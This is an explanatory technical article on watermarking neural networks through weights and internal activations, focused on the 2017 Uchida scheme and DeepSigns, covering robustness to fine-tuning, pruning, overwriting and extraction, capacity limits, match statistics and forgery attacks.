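# Watermarking neural networks through their internal activations, and how the marks survive fine-tuning, pruning and model extraction

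## What it means to mark a network from the inside

Neural network watermarking hides an owner's mark in a trained model so that the owner can later show that a suspect model descends from it. The idea comes from digital media, where publishers hide marks in images, audio and video. In a network, the mark can be hidden in the stored numbers that make up the model, in the answers it gives to certain inputs, or in the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Marks in the intermediate values, called feature-based watermarks, date from 2018 and use mostly the same methods as a 2017 scheme for writing a mark into the stored numbers.

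Owners want marks because a large model is expensive to train and almost free to copy. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around 40 million dollars. The trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who obtains it can run it, retrain it for another purpose, rename it and deny where it came from. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) adds that licences and access controls are harder to enforce on such files than on ordinary software.

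People sometimes dispute where a model came from. In June 2026 the developers of a language model called Nex objected to Rio-3.5, which IplanRIO, the IT company of the city of Rio de Janeiro, had presented as its own work. A complaint filed on the code-sharing site GitHub by a user called 00INDEX (2026) alleged that the numbers in Rio-3.5 were an element-by-element blend of about 60% Nex and 40% Qwen, Alibaba's open model. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) quotes a statement that then appeared on the Rio model's page, in which the team acknowledged the blend, apologised and said it had uploaded the wrong file. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) describes a dispute from a year earlier, in which Huawei rejected a claim that its Pangu Pro model derived from Qwen, based on an "extraordinary correlation" between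 the two. Both accusers relied on a resemblance between models, which is open to dispute, whereas a watermark is evidence that the owner plants beforehand.

### Weights, activations and who can see them

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds some constants, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. For layer m this is

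a⁽ᵐ⁾ = g(W⁽ᵐ⁾ a⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ᵐ⁾)

where W⁽ᵐ⁾ holds the weights, c⁽ᵐ⁾ the constants and g is the nonlinear function. The outputs a⁽ᵐ⁾ are the layer's activations. Once training ends the weights stay put, whatever the input. Activations exist only while the network is processing something, and they differ from one input to the next. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which small grids of weights called filters slide across the picture and each filter produces its own map of activations.

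Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and the training program repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce it. An engineer can add another term to the loss, provided it varies smoothly enough with the weights, and training will then reduce the sum. Watermarking schemes often add such a term.

How an owner checks for a mark depends on their access to the suspect model. In black-box verification, the owner sends inputs to the model and sees only its answers. White-box verification requires the model's weights or activations. *ComMark* (2025), which proposes a black-box scheme, describes black-box checking as more practical and more widely adopted. This makes sense, because a thief who sells online access to a stolen model has no reason to hand over its weights. However, Sangeeth and colleagues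 describe black-box marks as generally less robust, since a thief can tamper with the answers. White-box checks suit cases where the weights are public, as with Rio-3.5, or where a court or auditor can demand them.

White-box marks divide further into those the owner reads from the weights and those the owner reads from the activations. A smaller third family, which Yao and colleagues call passport-based, replaces certain layers with special ones. Researchers use different terms for these marks. In *DICTION*, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022) call weight marks "static" and activation marks "dynamic", whereas Sangeeth and colleagues count both as static and reserve "dynamic" for marks in a model's answers.

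### The 2017 template

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first scheme for marking a network, and nearly every later white-box scheme resembles it. The owner picks a signature b, a secret string of bits, and a convolutional layer to carry it.

The first step reduces the layer to one vector. Suppose the layer has 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights for each of 64 input channels. The owner averages the 64 filters position by position and flattens the result into a vector w of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers. Averaging makes w independent of the filters' order, which matters because someone could shuffle the filters and adjust the next layer to match without changing what the network computes.

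Next the owner multiplies w by a secret matrix A with one column per signature bit, and applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

y = σ(wA)

A value yⱼ of at least 0.5 counts as a 1, and a lower value counts as a 0. In an unmarked network, the resulting bits are noise. When Uchida and colleagues read a 256-bit signature from a network that did not contain it, the bit error rate (BER), or share of wrong bits, was 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected from coin flips.

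To put the signature in, they add a watermark regulariser to the training loss. It is the cross-entropy between the bits the owner wants and the values the layer currently yields:

d(b, y) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

In a toy example with three weights and one bit, the weights are w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the column of A is (1, 0.5, −1.5). Their product is −0.45 and its sigmoid is 0.39, which gives a bit of 0. If the owner wants a 1, the penalty is −log 0.39, or about 0.94, and gradient descent moves w along the column of A. One step of size 0.5 moves w to roughly (0.51, 0.05, −0.06). The product is now 0.62 and the sigmoid 0.65, which gives a bit of 1. This is the same as ordinary classifier training, except that A, which would normally be learned, stays fixed while w, which would normally be fixed data, changes.

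The mark need not make the network less accurate. Uchida and colleagues argue that deep networks have far more weights than they need, so many different settings perform about equally well, and the regulariser only has to steer training towards one that also encodes the signature. Consistent with this, the test error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was 8.04% without a mark and 7.97% with one. When they instead took a finished network and changed w directly, ignoring the original task, they could embed the full signature only at a test error of 10.57% or more.

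The choice of A matters too. They tried matrices that tied each bit to a single weight or to the difference between two weights, and both visibly distorted the distribution of weights in the layer. A matrix of random numbers, which spread each bit over all of w, worked best, and later schemes mostly kept it. The paper became known for showing that all 256 bits survived when 65% of the marked layer's weights were set to zero.

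### Swapping weights for activations

Bellafqira and Coatrieux rewrote this scheme and its successors in a common form. A white-box scheme needs a function Ext, which extracts some numbers from the model M, and a function Proj, the projection, which turns those numbers into signature bits. Each has its own secret key. The owner wants

Proj(Ext(M)) = b

and gets there by training the model on the total loss

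E = E₀ + λ · d(Proj(Ext(M)), b)

where E₀ is the loss for the model's actual job, d measures the distance between the bits read and the bits wanted, and λ sets how hard the regulariser pulls. In the 2017 scheme Ext(M) is the averaged filter vector w, Proj is σ(wA), and d is the cross-entropy above.

Now let the owner choose a trigger set, a secret collection of inputs, and run it through the model up to some layer. Write f(x) for that layer's activations on input x. An activation mark needs one substitution:

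Ext(M) = average of f(x) over the trigger set

A scheme can project a layer's output instead of its weights and leave the 2017 scheme's matrix, sigmoid, cross-entropy and total loss unchanged. This is the core of DeepSigns, the first such scheme, published in 2018, though it also adds further terms. In *WaterMAS*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024) describe another relative of the 2017 scheme in the same way. RIGA, a later weight-based scheme, keeps Ext close to the 2017 original but changes Proj by training a neural network to replace the matrix, while DICTION changes both Ext and Proj.

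Marking activations instead of weights changes where the mark is stored. The 2017 regulariser acts directly on the weights of one layer. Activations at a given layer depend on every layer before it, so an activation regulariser adjusts the weights of all those layers together, and no single block of numbers in the file contains the signature. The trigger inputs give the owner a second secret, because someone who steals the matrix A cannot read the mark without them.

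A mark is also hard to hide. Uchida and colleagues saw no significant difference in weight distribution between marked and unmarked networks when A was random. Bellafqira and Coatrieux, citing later work by Wang and Kerschbaum, disagree, saying the mark is easy to detect from the weight distribution and easy to erase without the key. The later finding deserves more weight because it rests on attempts to attack the scheme. According to Bellafqira and Coatrieux, DeepSigns disturbs the weights less, which is one of the main reasons to prefer marking activations.

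### Four things that can happen to a copy

A surrogate model is any model derived from a marked one by altering or imitating it. Four ways to produce a surrogate are common in tests.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, here without the watermark regulariser, so the weights may drift away from the signature. It is the most likely of the four and often innocent, since people routinely adapt published models to new tasks. Uchida and colleagues found no wrong bits after fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues retested the scheme in 2025 on other small image classifiers. They found no wrong bits in several cases, but up to 8% when a network trained on CIFAR-10 was fine-tuned on the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100.

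Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, to reduce the computation needed to run a model. A mark like the 2017 one survives pruning well because each bit is the sign of a weighted sum, and the smallest weights contribute least to that sum.

In overwriting, a thief embeds a second mark by the same method, hoping to destroy the first. The 2017 scheme is weak against this attack. In early trials by Uchida and colleagues, a second 256-bit mark corrupted 30.9% of the first one's bits in the layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in a layer with 2,304, which has more room for two marks. When Yao and colleagues set the thief's regulariser to 1,000 times the strength of the owner's, only 53.9% of the original bits could still be read correctly, which is close to guessing, and the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same. They point out, though, that a thief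 who adds a mark without removing the old one has gained little, because only the owner can produce a version of the model without the other's mark.

In model extraction, the copier sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them, leaving the original file unchanged. The best-known form is distillation, which engineers also use legitimately to compress their own large models into smaller ones. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that its competitor Moonshot distilled on a wide scale. Extraction is the hardest case for a white-box mark because the new model has its own weights and perhaps a different number of layers. It is trained to match the original's outputs, which it can do without reproducing the marked activations in any hidden layer.

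Tests of all four usually assume a thief with limited computing power. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone with enough computing power could train a model from scratch and would not need to steal one. Removing the mark also has to leave the model useful, because the thief wants a working network.

### What a good mark must do

Researchers have drawn up many lists of requirements for watermarks, which overlap a lot but show little agreement on names. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses "harmlessness" and "stealthiness" where older papers use "fidelity" and "secrecy". Five requirements account for most of what is on these lists.

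Fidelity means that the marked model performs as well as an unmarked one. Robustness means that the mark survives changes to the model, at least those that leave the model useful. Capacity is the number of bits the mark can hold, and it trades off against fidelity. Each signature bit places one condition on w, so Uchida and colleagues advise using fewer bits than w has entries. When they embedded 2,048 bits in a layer with 1,152 entries, the test error rose to 8.93%, from 7.98% with 256 bits.

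Secrecy means that outsiders cannot find, read or alter the mark. De Sousa Trias and colleagues rightly complain that researchers have seldom studied secrecy for its own sake. Most have assumed that a long key is enough and that the attacker never obtains it.

The fifth requirement, integrity, is that an unmarked model must almost never test positive, or the owner could accuse innocent people. The 2017 list omits it, but later papers, including *SEW* (2026), add it. *DeepTracer* (2025) writes the condition as P[Verify(f, V) = 1] ≈ 0, where f is an unmarked model and V is the owner's verification key.

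That condition assumes that the accuser is honest and fixed the key in advance. If a claimant may choose the matrix A after seeing the model, the 2017 scheme offers no protection. The claimant can read a 1 from any network by using w itself as the column of A, or a 0 by using −w. Yao and colleagues tested a version of this forgery. They trained a matrix to fit an invented signature, left the model untouched, and read every invented bit correctly. To counter this, they compute the signature from the matrix with a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input irreversibly. A forger who adjusts the matrix to fit a signature then changes the signature too, and in their tests forged marks matched only about half the bits.

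## Embedding a bit string in activation averages: DeepSigns, 2018–2019

DeepSigns hides its signature in the average activations of a few secretly chosen classes. Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar presented it in *DeepSigns* (2018) as an improvement on the 2017 weight scheme, and published a revised version in 2019 with a changed regulariser and more tests. The name covers both a feature-based watermark, which embeds a string of bits in a hidden layer, and a largely unrelated yes-or-no mark in the model's answers.

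### Choosing where the signature goes

The hidden-layer scheme starts from the way a classifier's activations cluster. When a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes processes the training images, a hidden layer with M units maps each image to a point in M-dimensional space. Images of the same class, such as frogs, tend to land near each other because the later layers have to tell the classes apart. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues describe these points with a Gaussian mixture model, a blend of S bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre. They set S to the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10. They cite earlier work for the view that hidden activations look roughly Gaussian, but concede that the fit may not be strict and add that another distribution could be used instead.

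The owner then prepares four secrets:

1. A set T of s classes, picked at random from the S.
2. A trigger set of training images from those classes. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues used 1% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 means 500 images.
3. A projection matrix A with M rows and N columns, every entry an independent draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).
4. A random signature b, with N bits for each chosen class and so s × N bits in all.

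In its two smallest image classifiers, DeepSigns marks the layer just before the output. This layer has 512 units, so a 4-bit signature needs a matrix of 512 × 4 = 2,048 random numbers. As in the 2017 scheme, the random columns make every bit depend on all the units.

### The two regularisers

To embed the signature, the owner fine-tunes the network on a loss with three parts:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

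Here L₀ is the classifier's ordinary loss. L₁ is a clustering term, which shapes the chosen clusters, and L₂ is a signature term, which writes the bits. In the 2019 version, Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar define the clustering term as

L₁ = Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² − Σᵢ Σᵤ ‖μᵢ − μᵤ‖²

where i runs over the chosen classes and u over all the others. The vector fᵢ(x) holds the layer's activations for an image x of class i, μᵢ is the centre of that class's cluster, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two points. The sum before the minus sign is small when images of a chosen class sit close to their centre. The sum after it is large when the chosen centres lie far from the unchosen ones, and since it counts negatively, training also pushes them apart.

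The signature term is

L₂ = −Σᵢ Σⱼ [bᵢⱼ ln Gᵢⱼ + (1 − bᵢⱼ) ln(1 − Gᵢⱼ)], with G = σ(μA)

The matrix μ stacks the s chosen centres as rows, so μA has one entry for each signature bit. Here σ is the sigmoid, and bᵢⱼ is the bit the owner wants at position j in class i. This term is the 2017 watermark regulariser with cluster centres in place of averaged weights. The factors λ₁ and λ₂, both set to 0.01, control the strength of the two terms.

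The signature term includes the centres but not the activations. The centres are trainable variables, which training adjusts alongside the network's weights. The signature term moves each centre to a position that encodes the right bits, and the clustering term pulls the activations of real images towards it. If the activations didn't move towards the centres, the network would not carry the signature even though the centres encoded it. To read the mark, the owner averages the activations of the trigger images and uses that average in place of μᵢ.

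The 2018 clustering term was different. For an image x of class y it was

‖μᵧ − f(x)‖² − Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − f(x)‖²

with i running over every class except y. It pushed each image's activations away from the centres of all the other classes, to make the whole layer fit the Gaussian mixture. The 2019 term only isolates the marked clusters, and it does nothing to keep two marked clusters apart from each other. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) gives the separation another purpose, better classification. Whatever the purpose, the formula rewards separation without limit, and only the small λ₁ and the pull of L₀ hold it back. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues warn that a large λ₁ can cost accuracy, because the classifier's own loss then counts for less, while a very small one leaves the activations too loosely clustered.

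The papers do not make clear which images the network sees during this fine-tuning. Bellafqira and Coatrieux, who rebuilt DeepSigns to compare their own scheme with it, could not tell whether it was the trigger set alone. When they used only the trigger set, accuracy on new images dropped. They then used the whole training set and applied the signature term only to trigger images. This kept the accuracy, but fewer bits could be embedded because 99% of the images pulled the layer towards classification and only 1% towards the signature.

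Darvish Rouhani and colleagues report that DeepSigns adds as little as 2.2% to training time. The extra computation is small because both terms reuse activations that the network computes anyway. Their code is on GitHub under the name *DeepSigns*.

### One step by hand

A layer with three units, one chosen class and two signature bits is small enough to work through. Let the centre be μ = (0.8, −0.4, 0.5) and the columns of A be a₁ = (1, 0.5, −0.2) and a₂ = (−0.6, 1, 0.4). The owner wants both bits to read 1. At the start:

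μ·a₁ = 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, with sigmoid 0.62, which reads 1

μ·a₂ = −0.48 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.68, with sigmoid 0.34, which reads 0

The signature term is −ln 0.62 − ln 0.34, or about 1.56. Its gradient with respect to μ is Σⱼ (Gⱼ − bⱼ)aⱼ, so a descent step moves μ along each column by the gap between the wanted bit and the current sigmoid. The gap is 0.38 for bit 1 and 0.66 for bit 2. One step of size 1 gives

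μ + 0.38a₁ + 0.66a₂ ≈ (0.78, 0.45, 0.69)

The products are now 0.87 and 0.26, both bits are read as 1, and the signature term has fallen to 0.92. In real training, the factor of 0.01 makes each step much smaller and L₀ also affects the same activations, so embedding takes many steps.

Bit 1 was already correct, but the step still pushed its product further from zero, and that extra distance protects the bit later. The push fades as the product grows, to 0.12 when the product reaches 2 and below 0.01 when it reaches 5. The two bits also interfere slightly. Because a₁·a₂ is −0.18, the move that repaired bit 2 reduced bit 1's product by about 0.12, but bit 1's own push more than made up for this. Long random columns are nearly perpendicular, so in a wide layer any one bit disturbs another very little, but with a long signature many such disturbances add up.

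The example has a negative entry in μ, which raises a problem with the published description. All the image classifiers in *DeepSigns* use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so their activations cannot average below zero. But a centre that encodes a random signature through a random matrix will usually need some negative entries. Bellafqira and Coatrieux noticed this and, to match the published performance, read the layer's weighted sums before ReLU. The example above also uses these sums.

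### How far the average can drift

Suppose someone later fine-tunes the marked model, and the average moves from μ to μ + δ. Bit j now depends on the sign of

(μ + δ)·aⱼ = μ·aⱼ + δ·aⱼ

The bit flips only if δ·aⱼ has the opposite sign to μ·aⱼ and a larger magnitude, so the magnitude of μ·aⱼ is the bit's margin, the largest opposing change it can withstand.

After the step above, the margins are 0.87 for bit 1 and 0.26 for bit 2. A drift of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) lowers the product for bit 2 by 0.12, and the bit still decodes as 1. A drift of (0.2, −0.2, 0) lowers it by 0.32, which flips bit 2, but increases the margin for bit 1. A drift of (0.2, 0.2, 0) has the same length but increases both margins, so whether a bit flips depends on the direction of the drift as well as its length.

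Much of the mark's robustness depends on keeping A secret, because someone who does not know A cannot aim the drift δ against one of its columns. If the drift is unrelated to A, then δ·aⱼ is roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖δ‖, the length of the drift. A bit whose margin is twice that length flips about 2.3% of the time, and one whose margin is three times that length flips about 0.1% of the time. In a 512-unit layer, a drift of the same length aimed directly against a column would change δ·aⱼ by about 23 times that standard deviation, since a column of 512 standard normal numbers has a length of about 23.

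Averaging also helps the mark survive further training. If training changed the activations of 500 trigger images independently, their mean would shift by only about 1/22 of a typical change. To shift the mean much, training has to move the activations in a common direction. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't harm the mark, because it leaves the sign of every product unchanged.

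This argument assumes that drift is unrelated to A, which may not hold. Embedding moved the average away from where the classifier alone would have put it, and further training without the regularisers may move it back. Reversing the step in the example flips bit 2 immediately. Bellafqira and Coatrieux suspect that a couple of passes through the training data could erase a mark this way when a long signature has moved the centres far.

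### Why longer signatures are harder to hold

Each extra bit adds a column to A, and with it one more condition on the same M numbers. Bellafqira and Coatrieux treat embedding as training a perceptron, the simplest kind of trained classifier, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and checks the sign. In DeepSigns, the centre μ serves as the weights, the columns of A are the training examples, and the signature bits are their labels. The perceptron must therefore sort N random vectors into arbitrary groups, and there is long-established theory on how many it can sort.

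A perceptron with M adjustable numbers can probably satisfy fewer than 2M random sign conditions. Well above 2M, success becomes exponentially unlikely. Thomas Cover proved this basic result in 1965, and *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima, 2025) restates it.

Tests of the 2017 weight scheme, which uses the same algebra, closely match this. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* reports that a layer with 576 averaged weights held 1,024 bits without error, but 28% of the bits were wrong at 2,048. A layer with 1,152 averaged weights held 2,048 bits and failed at 4,096. Both layers began to fail somewhere between 1.8 and 3.6 bits per weight.

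Fitting the bits in is only half the problem, because they also need margins. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, give a short derivation of a formula by Elizabeth Gardner for the best margin available. Let κ be the largest number for which some μ gives every bit a margin of at least κ‖μ‖. For large M and N,

M/N = E[max(0, κ − z)²]

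where z is a standard normal random number and E denotes the average over z. Solving this for a 512-unit layer gives the following ceilings:

| Signature bits N | Bits per unit | Best guaranteed margin κ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 11.3 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2.6 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 512 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0 |

These margins can be compared directly with drift, because a random drift half as long as μ changes each product by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5‖μ‖. A 4-bit signature with the best possible margins would be almost unaffected. With 256 bits, the most vulnerable bits would be two standard deviations from flipping, and with 512 bits only one.

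A longer signature is also more likely to contain an error. If each bit flips independently with probability 2.3%, a 4-bit signature survives intact about 91% of the time and a 128-bit one about 5% of the time. An owner could accept a few wrong bits, but the 2019 paper uses an error-free reading as its criterion for a match.

In practice, DeepSigns can embed far fewer bits than the ceiling of two per unit. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues found that accuracy fell and bit errors rose as N grew, and they give limits of 64 bits for an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier and 128 for their CIFAR-10 networks. In a 512-unit layer, that is an eighth or a quarter of a bit per unit. This is probably because μ can point anywhere in theory, but a working classifier needs its clusters to stay roughly where they are. ReLU's non-negative outputs may restrict μ further.

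A mark can still survive with a thin margin. The 2021 survey lists a 4,096-bit weight mark in 2,304 averaged weights, close to the theoretical limit, that kept every bit through 20 rounds of fine-tuning on the original data. Such fine-tuning evidently moves those averages very little. The mark is at greater risk when someone retrains the model on new data.

### Why activations rather than weights

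Like Uchida and colleagues, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues rely on spare capacity in deep networks to hold a watermark, but they argue, for several reasons, that activations are a better place for it than weights.

Darvish Rouhani and colleagues argue that fixed weights limit how much a mark can store, whereas activations offer more flexibility because they vary with the input. Activations are more flexible, since the owner can choose classes and trigger images as well as a layer, and can mark several layers at once. But the claim about capacity does not hold up. Each centre is subject to the same kind of limit as a weight vector, and in the tests above the weight scheme stored thousands of bits while DeepSigns managed 128. The 2021 survey calls DeepSigns' payload "quite limited". Darvish Rouhani and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that capacity is no obstacle once there is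 enough for the owner's information. That is fair, but it weakens capacity as a reason to prefer activations.

Resistance to overwriting is a stronger argument. Embedding a second mark could corrupt nearly a third of the bits in the 2017 scheme, while Darvish Rouhani and colleagues reported no bit errors for theirs after the same attack. The second mark in their test used new trigger images and a new matrix, so there was little reason for training to change the projections of the original averages onto the original matrix's columns. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues also wanted a mark that did not visibly change the distribution of the weights.

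Weight marks are useless when a thief offers only online access to a model, as the 2018 paper notes, but the hidden-layer mark in DeepSigns has the same limitation. The paper describes an owner who sends trigger images to a remote service and gets the hidden activations back, but a thief has no more reason to hand over the activations than the weights. Only the DeepSigns mark in the output layer addresses this case.

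### The 1-bit mark in the output layer

A classifier's final output has to match the correct labels, which leaves little freedom to move it towards a signature. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues conclude that the output layer can hold only a 1-bit mark, which is either present or absent and carries no message. Other researchers call this a zero-bit mark. Embedding it uses neither the projection matrix nor the two regularisers.

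The owner instead trains the model to give arbitrary labels to a few unusual images. The owner first maps the training images' activations to find regions that hardly any of them reach, then generates random images, keeps those whose activations fall in these regions, and gives each a random label. Fine-tuning on a mixture of these and ordinary training images, at a tenth of the original learning rate, teaches the model the labels with little effect on its performance on its normal task.

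Some of the random images are poor evidence because the unmarked model also gives them the intended label. So the owner starts with 20 times as many images as needed (400 for a final set of 20) and keeps only those that the marked model labels as intended and the unmarked model does not. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the final set and counts how many labels differ from the intended ones. An unrelated ten-class model should match a random label about one time in ten.

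Earlier schemes of this type used adversarial examples, inputs close to the border between two classes. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues objected that different models trained for the same task often have similar borders, so an independently trained model might give the answers meant to identify a copy. They expected the empty regions to differ more between models.

Results reported for "DeepSigns" can refer to either the hidden-layer mark or the output-layer mark. On ImageNet, the largest image collection in the 2019 paper, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues marked only the output layer. They tested the hidden-layer mark on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The signature in the film-review network was four bits long.

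## Reading the mark and judging a match

To check a suspected copy of a model marked with DeepSigns, the owner uses the secrets saved when the mark was embedded: the layer, the chosen classes, the trigger images, the matrix A and the signature b. The check has four steps.

1. Run the trigger images through the suspect model and record the marked layer's activations.
2. Average the activations over the images of each chosen class. These averages stand in for the centres μ.
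3. Multiply each average by A and apply the sigmoid. Results above 0.5 become 1s and the rest become 0s.
4. Compare these bits with b. The share that differ is the BER.

Each bit depends only on the sign of its product. The earlier example had the columns a₁ = (1, 0.5, −0.2) and a₂ = (−0.6, 1, 0.4) and the signature 11. If a suspect model's average is (0.7, 0.4, 0.6), the products are 0.78 and 0.22, so the bits are 11 and the BER is 0. If an unrelated model's average is (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), the products are 0.51 and −0.12, so the bits are 10 and the BER is 0.5.

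Reading the mark takes little computation. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues count one ordinary pass through the network for each trigger image, plus an average and a multiplication by the matrix A. However, the suspect layer must have as many units as A has rows, and the units must be in their original order, or the products are meaningless.

### Getting at the activations

Anyone can download public weights, but to see private ones the mark's owner needs someone who can compel disclosure, most plausibly a court hearing a lawsuit. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, designed one of their white-box checks for use only at law enforcement's request. A defendant might hand over a different model from the one it sells access to, so an examiner would also have to check that the two give the same answers. Some newer schemes need less access. *SEAL*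 (2025), for example, marks language models with 64 bits by default and can also read the mark in a black-box setting.

A lawsuit can also expose the owner's secrets. In *ZKROWNN*, Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023) point out that the owner may have to show the key to several parties, and that anyone who has it can find and remove the mark. They therefore carry out the DeepSigns reading as a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation gives a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The suspect model and the highest acceptable BER are public, while the trigger images, matrix, layer and signature stay secret. In the fastest case, a proof took 11 seconds to produce and a millisecond to check. The claimant still needs the suspect model's weights to produce the proof.

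### The odds of an accidental match

Suppose that each bit read from an unrelated model is a fair coin flip. The number of correct bits out of N then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of getting at least k right is

P = 2⁻ᴺ · [C(N, k) + C(N, k+1) + … + C(N, N)]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of N. All four bits of a 4-bit signature match with probability 1/16. With 128 bits, an unrelated model should get about 64 right, and it gets 96 or more right about 6 times in a billion.

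| Signature bits | Chance that all match | Chance that at least 75% match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 5 in 16 |
| 32 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 290 |
| 64 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 26,000 |
| 128 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

A 4-bit signature is therefore very weak evidence, yet when Darvish Rouhani and colleagues marked the hidden layers of three image classifiers in 2018, they used 4-bit signatures in two of them. They tested six unmarked models for false alarms, but assumed access only to the models' answers. Checking six unrelated models for a 4-bit hidden mark would have given about a 32% chance of at least one accidental match. They also count a match in any one marked layer as enough, so each additional layer with its own short signature adds another chance of a false alarm.

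### Exact matches and tolerance

DeepSigns' rule that the BER must be zero minimises false alarms for a given signature length, but a single flipped bit makes it miss a real copy. If fine-tuning flips each bit with probability 10%, a 128-bit signature has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of surviving intact. A rule that tolerates up to 32 wrong bits would almost never miss that copy, and its false-alarm rate would still be only 6 in a billion. An honest owner is therefore much better off with some tolerance for a signature this long. A 4-bit signature is too short to allow this, since accepting one error raises the false-alarm rate from 6% to 31%.

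The usual way to set the tolerance is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and allow as many wrong bits as it permits. In *ActiveMark*, a scheme for large vision models, Chistyakova and Pautov (2025) allow 5 wrong bits out of 32. If each bit from an unrelated model has a one-half chance of matching, the model would pass on a given image about once in 18,000 times. They make the test stricter by counting how many of a large set of images pass. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026), which marks video generators, calculates misses with the same binomial formula, but replaces one half with the probability that a bit survives.

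A judge can also measure a threshold instead of calculating one. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to do this, drawing on earlier work by Nils Lukas and others. The threshold can be the highest score among independently trained models, the lowest score among known copies, or an average over both groups. For one early mark in the answers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, these thresholds were 10%, 48% and 29% of the trigger labels, respectively. A threshold of 10% makes false accusations easy, and one of 48% lets a thief escape by degrading the mark a little.

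### When the coins are not fair

The binomial calculation assumes that each bit matches with probability one half, independently of the others. This can hold even when the activations are neither random nor independent. It does if the owner drew every signature bit by a fair coin flip and neither A nor the suspect model depends on the result. Each bit of b then has an even chance of matching the bit extracted from the suspect model, even if the extracted bits are mostly zeros or mostly ones. DeepSigns specifies a random signature and draws A separately, so the calculation is sound for an honest owner.

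The chance of an accidental match comes from the owner's random choice of key, which is not repeated for each suspect model. If a key happens to match a popular public model, it will probably also match many of the models fine-tuned from it, so ten such matches would be little better evidence than one.

The assumption fails if the signature is not random. For instance, an owner might encode a company name, in which some bit patterns are far more common than others. The assumption can also fail when the projection is learned, because a network trained to output b from a marked model may output parts of b from other models too.

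Even without that problem, trained projections can be strongly biased. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that one bit of a trained image watermark decoder came out as 1 on about 95% of unmarked images. If an owner's signature has a 1 in that position, a match there is almost no evidence of a watermark. A correction called whitening, which rescales and mixes the outputs to make them less biased and less correlated, brought the most biased bit down to 68%, compared with 52% for simulated fair coins.

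*ActiveMark* deals with bias by estimating the match rate from independent models and using it in the formula. This is better than assuming one half, but the formula still treats the bits as independent and equally likely to match. The video scheme's developers also acknowledge biased bits but report that these did not undermine their measured error rates.

Estimates of how often a test will miss a real mark are less reliable. One aggressive round of fine-tuning can shift the average activations a long way and flip many bits together, so treating bit errors as independent can make an error tolerance look safer than it is.

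### Reading a signature that nobody embedded

All this assumes that the owner fixed the key before looking at the suspect model. Like the 2017 scheme, DeepSigns offers no protection if a claimant can choose the key afterwards. In the example above, the unrelated model gave a product of −0.12 with a₂, which reads as 0. Replacing a₂ with −a₂ makes the product 0.12, which reads as 1. By flipping the sign of every column that gives the wrong bit, a claimant can read any string from any network with a BER of zero, without changing the network. The altered matrix looks normal because the entries of A come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so −a₂ is as likely a draw as a₂.

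Fan and colleagues set out this objection in general form in 2019. They took the idea from image watermarking, where researchers call it an ambiguity attack. The forger leaves the owner's mark in place and produces a rival one. Fan and colleagues argue that a forger can always do this if the model's performance doesn't depend on the key. The forger freezes the weights and adjusts the key until it passes the check.

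Fan and colleagues tried forging a signature in the 2017 weight scheme, which they confusingly call "feature-based". They trained a new matrix to yield an invented 256-bit signature, which took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the model, and used none of the training data. Every invented bit read correctly, and the forged matrix was hard to tell from the real one. The real and forged signatures both still read perfectly after they fine-tuned the model for two other image tasks.

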